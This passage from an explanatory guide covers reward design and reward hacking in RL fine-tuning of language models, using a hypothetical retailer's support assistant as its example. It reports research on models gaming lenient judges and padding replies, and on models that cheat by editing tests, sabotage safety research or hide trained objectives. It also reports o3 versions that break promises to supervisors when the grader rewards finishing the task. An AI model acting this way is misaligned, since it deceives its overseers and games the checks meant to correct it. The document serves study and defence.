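| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| With conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| With diversity as well | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| With semantic quality as well | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The same rewards, with penalties on particular words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversion more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the advertisements became repetitive, less accurate and less relevant. Restoring those qualities cut the predicted rate by more than half. Even so, in a live test the full system's actual conversion rate was 9.2% higher than that of Baidu's older production model, and a greater share of its text passed compliance screening. A retailer that rewarded predicted customer satisfaction would face a similar trade-off between predicted satisfaction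 and accuracy.

The last row shows a way to reduce the conflict. GRPO normally rewards or penalises a reply as a whole, so one banned phrase also counts against the good sentences around it. Wang and colleagues applied the penalties for banned words and overused phrases only to the words that triggered them, and all the measures improved slightly. The retailer could do the same for any fault that code can locate exactly.

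Developers can also introduce the rewards in stages. Tencent first trained its model only for compliance and the correct output format, then added the rewards for few edits and coherent wording. Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler versions:

| Training | Compliant | Sentences edited | Compliant and coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 82.6% | 7.7 | 72.2% |
| Compliance reward only | 89.9% | 11.3 | 77.5% |
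| All rewards from the start | 83.1% | 6.6 | 77.2% |
| Compliance first, then all rewards | 85.5% | 7.5 | 81.0% |

When trained with all the rewards from the start, the model made few edits but achieved almost none of the possible gain in compliance over SFT. The staged version balanced compliance and light editing better, and in a three-day live test advertisers adopted its rewrites 21% more often than the SFT model's. The version trained for compliance alone was still the most compliant, so a company with a strict legal duty might accept its heavier editing.

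ByteDance also found that staged training worked better, with a hallucination rate of 19.7%, compared to 25.4% when it used every reward from the start. But its staged process included an extra round of SFT on new data, which may explain part of the difference. The retailer could similarly train for correct answers and no forbidden promises first, then add the warmth reward once most replies meet both requirements.

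## How a model learns to satisfy the scorer instead of the standard

Suppose the retailer's scorer rates each reply at its true quality plus some error. If the policy writes 100 replies and the retailer keeps the one with the highest score, that reply is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. Choosing from 10,000 replies would turn up better replies, but also larger overestimates. Training has much the same effect, because it makes high-scoring replies more common whether their scores come from quality or error.

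Random errors mainly slow training. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, quality improves half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow as the policy changes. Reply length is a common cause of this growth. Among the replies the retailer used to build its reward model, the longer ones may have been better because they explained more. The reward model then scores longer replies higher, and the policy learns to write replies far longer than any in that set, until the extra words only annoy the customer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

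### The experiment that measured the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised before this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the reference model to check the results.

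The reference score rose at first and then fell, both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the reference score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the early gain faster, and a larger β makes the damage start sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

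For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of replies. The table uses invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and assumes for simplicity that the proxy score equals d.

| Replies to choose from | Proxy score | Reference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies gives almost the same quality as choosing from four, although the proxy score is about four times as high. The proxy scores don't show where quality peaked.

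Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better reference scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The reference model was a substitute for people, so the experiment leaves out mistakes in human labels. If support leads tend to choose replies that merely sound right, the retailer has another source of error that these curves don't include.

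### What later work changed

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

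Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3. If the retailer went from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000, the formula suggests that its best achievable gain would grow by about 13%, and at $2 to $5 per comparison the extra labels would cost $90,000 to $225,000.

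The researchers tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They haven't yet tested it with human labels or with full reinforcement learning.

### Credit that a better judge would refuse

A rubric states the criteria, but a judge still has to apply them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

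The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same replies against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit was false:

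exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

If the judge newly passes criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the exploitation rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
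| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was false. The judge's score was still rising, but the panel's had levelled off about halfway through. The policy's score on HealthBench, an outside test, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipping to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

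The strong judge's steady rate is harder to interpret. A judge's ordinary mistakes also count as false credit whenever they appear at one check but not the previous one, so part of the 15% to 21% may be noise that the policy never learned to exploit. The panel can also be wrong, and the strong judge matched medical experts' marks about as well as the panel members did. The measure also misses some false credit because it counts only unanimous rejections. The rise in the rate under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the level of either rate.

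The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. The examples here are the retailer's.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36% | Gives the deadline and explains how to return the item | Gives only the deadline |
| Treats something implied as stated | 35% | Says that the return is free | "We'll take care of everything" |
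| Accepts something related but less precise | 29% | Says that the refund takes five working days | "Refunds are usually quick" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both. Both judges had instructions to pass a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, so telling a judge to be strict isn't enough. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first type. For the other two, the retailer could require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion.

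The third type may also explain why early models in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist study wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview touches on every topic in the checklist, so a lenient judge may accept it.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also raise its score honestly, by meeting more of the criteria, and still write worse replies. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

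| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The size of this reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges who had no rubric to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Many people would agree with these instructions, but they favour the original model's shorter replies. Human readers might have been less severe.

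The rubrics probably explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and those for what it should avoid carried 8.6% (the rest fitted neither group). During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, whereas the facts it should contain are easy to list.

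Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53). They also contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall, since the proportion that were false barely changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this link correlational because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics and train again. Length, completeness and errors all increased over the same training run, so something else could have caused all three increases. A controlled test would compare a model trained on the original rubrics with one trained on a more balanced version.

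The retailer's rubric from the earlier section, with weights of +4, +2 and −4, is better balanced because 40% of its total weight penalises a fault. But the only fault it penalises is making forbidden promises, so the language model could triple the length of every reply without losing points.

### What a support team would notice

The training dashboard will probably look healthy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes the usual pattern as a training reward that keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and decline. It also lists wordy, confident-sounding answers as a typical symptom. The support team is more likely to notice changes like these:

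| What the replies look like | Likely cause | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They repeat the refund rules or list remedies that don't apply | The rubric rewards inclusion and doesn't penalise padding | Median length for each type of message |
| They open with "We're so sorry for the inconvenience", even when the customer only asked about opening hours | The judge accepts a stock apology as acknowledging the customer's problem | Share of replies with the most common openings |
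| They tell the customer to read the full terms after a plain question with a plain answer | A criterion rewards disclaimers wherever they appear | Share of replies with a disclaimer |
| They all have the same headings and bullet points | A general criterion such as "well organised" applies to every message | Share of replies that use the template |
| They end by saying that they have fully answered the question | The judge believes the policy's description of its own reply | Phrases such as "this fully resolves" |

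Some of these habits have appeared in experiments. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, the model went from meeting 25.6% of disclaimer criteria to meeting 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

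More apologies may be an improvement if the original replies were cold, so a rising count doesn't prove reward hacking. To check, the retailer can compare how often the policy apologises with how often the retailer's support leads do on similar messages. It can also have the leads choose between replies from early and late in training, without seeing the scores.

### Planting faults in a judge

In a normal training run, nobody knows exactly which faults the judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted the faults themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. The feature was a particular word or phrase, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed layout. Because they also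 recorded the score without the bonus, they could see when the two scores diverged.

The policy learned to exploit the fault in six of eight runs. It began using friendly closings at about step 68 in one run, but took until about step 460 or later to adopt self-praise. It adopted features sooner when they already tended to appear in good replies, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good content. Six runs are not many, but if the pattern holds, the retailer should watch for stock apologies first, since many good replies about missing parcels already contain one.

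Once the policy discovered a feature, its use usually spread quickly. Self-praise did the most damage. In one run, it lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas the same training without the planted fault raised the score to 47.4. Some of the other affected models scored about as well as before on a general chat test, so a public benchmark can miss this kind of decline.

The researchers also built an AI agent that used training logs to find when the hacking began. It could read the prompts, replies, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate score without the bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and in five it estimated the start to within 16 steps of the reference point. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. A single reply that ends with "Feel free to ask" looks normal, and the habit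 shows only when a reader compares early replies with later ones.

The agent cost about five cents per run, so it would be cheap to try. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

A person can use the same method. The retailer would compare the highest-scoring replies from the start and end of training, pick a habit that looks suspicious, and count it at widely spaced checkpoints. It would then look more closely at the steps where the count rises.

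### Better judges and more balanced rubrics

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported way to limit this problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In their science runs, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. The stronger judge therefore prevented much of the decline, but not all.

The extra cost is small for the retailer. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, scoring 80,000 replies of the length assumed earlier would cost about $40 with GPT-4o-mini and $840 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Saving $800 on the judge makes little sense when two support leads have already spent 50 hours grading replies to check it. The retailer should keep a different model, preferably from another company, for checking the results.

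There is little direct evidence that negative criteria fix an incomplete rubric, though they are the natural remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest them as a next step but didn't test them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the machine-written pitfall criteria left the score unchanged. T-Tech had more success with its ten checks, which came from people's complaints about the agent's own answers. Negative criteria may work best when they describe faults the policy has developed, which means adding them after a trial run. The retailer could also follow Viswanathan and colleagues and add one broad criterion, such as "The reply contains nothing that this customer doesn't need".

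### KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping

A KL penalty slows both good and bad changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the reference score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like ending the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, in all four main runs, but this didn't prevent hacking. A larger penalty might have delayed the hacking, but it would also have slowed improvement.

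Ensembles combine several scorers so that a reply has to satisfy more than one. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, so combining similar judges may achieve less than the retailer hopes.

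Early stopping means saving the policy at regular intervals and keeping the version with the best reference score. This works only if the reference score is independent of the training judge. In the weak-judge runs, the training score was highest at or near the last step, so it gave no reason to stop early.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, has it write replies, and measures how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric:

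gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. The retailer could calculate the gap on any open model without paying for judge calls.

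The gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. The panel's rubric score has the same limitation. In the strong-judge medical run, both kept improving until late in training, yet the judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The retailer therefore also needs a comparison that doesn't use the rubric. Every 25 steps or so, the leads could compare 50 new replies with the original model's replies to the same messages, and the retailer could stop the run if the leads begin to prefer the original. The leads could also supply new labels for updating the scorer, which a later section covers.

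The same experiment also supports trying a prompt first. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the trained model's best score without the rubric (0.38). These rubrics often contained the facts the answer needed, so a style guide wouldn't help as much.

A short run may also end before quality starts to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model had written roughly 500,000 replies when the panel's score peaked under the weak judge, more than six times the retailer's planned 80,000. The comparison is rough because other training settings also matter, and the exploitation rate was already 39% when first measured.

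### Rubric dropout

In a method published in August 2026, Yang and colleagues make the rubric less predictable by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and scoring the replies on the rest. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A stock phrase that satisfies only one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is removed, while a reply that is good in many ways scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

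The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen3 models of three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference score. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test rose to 72%. The table shows average reference scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

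| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are encouraging, but the medical gains may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once. They ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice, getting scores of 26.2 and 23.1, and the table shows only the higher score. The lower score is about the same as the score without dropout, and the 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than any gain in the medical rows.

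Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In the 8B science runs, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so a retailer that checks a reference score regularly and stops training at the peak would get most of the same benefit. Dropout is more useful when nobody can check often enough to find the peak.

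When several criteria repeat the same requirement, removing one has little effect because the others still reward the same habit. With 50% dropout, two duplicates both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It raised the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons, but did worse than ordinary dropout in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies in each group. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

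Dropout is a poor fit for a short rubric. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it would do nothing to the retailer's three-item example, whereas the medical training rubrics averaged about 30. It would also be risky for rules that are costly to break, because a training step that leaves out the criterion against forbidden promises wouldn't penalise them. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but haven't tested this. If the retailer tries dropout on a longer rubric, it should always keep the rules on accuracy and promises, and drop only criteria for style and completeness.

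## Effects on behaviour that the scorer never measured

Suppose a retailer trains its model to admit when the tracking data doesn't show where a parcel is, and a year later the same model also writes to suppliers and approves refunds. No scorer graded its emails to suppliers, so the retailer can't assume that the model will be honest in them. Training may have made the model honest in general, or it may only have taught it to write replies that the scorer marks as honest, and the two outcomes look the same during training.

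### When bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and its behaviour got worse in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) recounts that the model advised a bored user to try expired medicines, and that its money-making tips all involved theft and violence. The effects of other narrow training can spread similarly. When the team trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds, it also began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

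An organisation could easily reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also became deceptive and sabotaged safety research, neither of which the training had rewarded. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools.

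Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the last, called inoculation prompting, works by reducing the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. They consider it only a partial remedy, and cite later work in which such fixes hid the bad behaviour until a particular context triggered it.

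A later Anthropic experiment had more reassuring results. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the normal version on safety tests that didn't involve grading or hacking. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

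It isn't clear why the bad behaviour spread so much further in the insecure-code experiment. One possible explanation is that the model that cheated had a harmless reason, which was to pass its training tasks. In the insecure-code research, a model asked to write insecure code for a cybersecurity class could do so without becoming worse in general.

Most of this evidence concerns code, where a model can cheat outright. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that models can hack automated graders but can only flatter or subtly manipulate rubric-based ones, and that they treat people more like the latter. The blogger Nostalgebraist argues that reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate schemes do not. Neither idea is an experimental result, but both suggest that a retailer training for tone should worry more about flattery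 in unexpected places than about sabotage. The risk changes if the model can also close tickets or issue refunds and the scorer rewards it for doing so.

### A model that exploited its scorer's supposed preferences

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model whose aim was to get high scores from reward models. They first trained it on documents describing biases that reward models supposedly had. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of the 52 invented biases, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Further training taught it to hide its aim.

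A model that has learned to produce whatever the scorer rates highly can use any information it has about the scorer, so it doesn't have to discover each fault by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an aim, because the researchers created it on purpose. Still, the retailer should keep documents about its scorer, including lists of known faults, out of the policy's training data.

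*Diff Mining* also offers a way to look for hidden aims by comparing a model's next-word predictions before and after training. For the model with the invented biases, the words whose likelihood had risen most included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appeared in another of the biases. A company that trains an open-weight model has both versions, so it could make the same comparison.

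### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that tries to please its grader will behave like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research created cases where the two conflict. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

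They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and company leaders who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. If p₁ is how often a copy uses a style when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often the other copy uses it when the leaders prefer it, the measure is

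gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. The parties' preferences must conflict because, when the researchers described only one party's preference in early tests, models assumed that the other parties would want the same thing. A model could then follow the grader's taste while trying to please the user.

The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The preferences concerned harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gap between two parties changed little when neither was the grader.

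Another test concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

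The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty earned a reward, and much less honest when it didn't. A retailer that tested only the 9% condition would think training had made the model more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

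These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase over training comes from a single run. The researchers didn't test models trained for customer service. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Olmo may not be reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result can also mean that the invented documents didn't work well. They had to revise their own many times.

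### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

Reward-seeking is only one way for training to change behaviour that the scorer ignores. A trait can also become more common because it tends to appear in high-scoring replies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) predicts these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

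change in the trait's frequency = average of (w × z) − average of w × average of z

Here z is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability. The right-hand side is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose the retailer rewards warmth, and one update multiplies the probabilities of four equally likely replies, from warmest to coldest, by 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. If only the two warmest replies agree with a customer's mistaken complaint, the average of w × z is (1.2 + 1.1) / 4 = 0.575. The probability of agreeing therefore rises from 50% to 57.5%, although the scorer never measured agreement. If only the two coldest replies agreed, it would fall to 42.5%.

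The researchers demonstrated this in a toy policy trained with GRPO. A trait that played no part in the reward became more or less common according to its correlation with quality, but a trait that never appeared in any reply couldn't spread. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models. The retailer can make a rough forecast before training by scoring a few thousand replies and checking whether the high-scoring ones more often flatter, agree or leave something out.

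Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the trait. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model.

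This matters to a company that trains one model on many rewards. If the retailer has ten scorers for ten kinds of task, a trick that exploits one scorer raises the reward on about a tenth of the prompts, while working out what the current scorer rewards can raise it on all of them. That is a reason to add rewards only when they fix a known problem, and to avoid prompts that tell the model how its reply will be scored. But these are predictions about tendencies, and they don't establish how many rewards are too many for a short training run like the retailer's.

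### When good behaviour spreads

The best evidence that trained values can spread to behaviour the scorer never measured comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned them into difficult conversations in 12 subject areas, each with its own scoring criteria. In one example, an engineer wants to update the software of 620 working robots in 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good reply limits the update to a few idle robots and states the remaining risk.

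The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the normal mixture using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of honesty, safety and related behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

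Some of the tests measured much the same traits as the training, so two further experiments are more informative. In one, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. In the other, the researchers left out health and science, and the model still improved on health tests. The added training also partly protected the model when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. It got worse, but by less than a model without the added training.

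This supports rewarding good behaviour in varied situations. It is weaker evidence for teaching a model the reasons behind its principles, because the reward came from scoring criteria. Anthropic puts more emphasis on teaching reasons and says this makes its models more resistant to attack. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that nobody had directly compared the two approaches as of June 2026. The character training described earlier, which used statements of values without a scorer, also lasted when users told the model to drop its role, but that study didn't isolate the effect of giving reasons either.

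Jagadeesh and colleagues trained for virtues that most people share. An organisation's own standard may include some of these, such as admitting uncertainty, alongside rules that serve only the company. If the retailer wants honesty to carry over to supplier emails and refund decisions, it should reward honesty in several settings like these, even if it only needs the model for customer messages today.

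### When the company's interests differ from the customer's

Suppose a customer asks whether to buy a $30 protection plan for a kettle that already has a guarantee. Reply A explains that the guarantee covers faults for two years, so the plan may be unnecessary. Reply B describes the plan's three years of cover and free collection. Both replies are accurate and warm, and both get full marks under the rubric.

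The retailer then adds a small sales reward, worth 0.2 times the predicted chance of a sale. If that chance is 5% for A and 30% for B, their scores are 1.01 and 1.06. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of two, A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. The small sales reward determines the whole update because the replies' scores were otherwise equal. Over many such questions, the model learns to leave out facts that make a sale less likely.

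Rewarding customer satisfaction has a similar problem, because customers can't object to an omission they don't notice, and many people enjoy being told they are right. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users (see the next section). Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that good behaviour should also take account of users' long-term interests and the effects on other people, which a rating at the end of a chat can't measure.

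The retailer could add a criterion such as "If the customer already has the cover, the reply points this out" and give it more weight than any possible sales reward. Leaving sales out of the reward is safer, because nobody can write a criterion for every fact a salesperson might prefer to omit. The retailer can still measure sales after release and use them to choose between models that have passed the same honesty tests.

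### Who approves the criteria, and who can read them

There is little research on who inside a company should approve a scorer, so this is mostly a matter of judgement. The support leads know what a good reply looks like and should write the criteria. Someone responsible for customers' rights, such as a compliance officer, should be able to veto them, and that person's pay shouldn't depend on sales. The approval has to cover the weights and formulas as well as the wording, because the protection-plan example contains no objectionable sentence. The retailer should repeat the approval when it gives the model a new job.

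Customers should be able to read at least the standards that affect their decisions. Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026, and Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes it as an in-depth account of the personality the company wants Claude to have. The retailer's version could be a single page saying, for example, that its assistant mentions free remedies before paid ones. Publishing the standards lets customers complain when the model breaks a stated rule and discourages rules that a company would be embarrassed to defend.

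The retailer might withhold its fraud checks and precise weights, because a customer who knew exactly which phrases prompt a refund could use them dishonestly. This risk doesn't justify hiding a rule that favours the company over an honest customer.

### A test to run before and after training

The retailer can look for side effects by giving the model the same prompts before and after training. None of these prompts should appear in the training data.

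| Area | Example prompts | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | Read a long order history; calculate a partial refund; summarise a complaint | Correct answers |
| Safety | A request for another customer's address; a harmless question that sounds dangerous | Harmful replies and needless refusals |
| Honesty | A question the records can't answer; a customer who insists on a false claim; a request to check the model's own earlier mistake | Invented facts, false agreement and admitted errors |
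| Conflicts of interest | A customer who would be better off with the cheaper product | Replies that point this out |
| Work with tools | A ticket that the model can close without solving the problem | Shortcuts taken |
| Distant subjects | An email to a supplier; a medical question; a short program | People's preferences, without knowing which model wrote each reply |

Public tests can supplement these. Jagadeesh and colleagues used MASK and DeceptionBench for honesty, School of Reward Hacks for cheating, and AgentHarm among their broader safety tests. No one test can replace the others, since the average correlation between scores on different tests of this kind was only about 0.1 across OpenAI's models.

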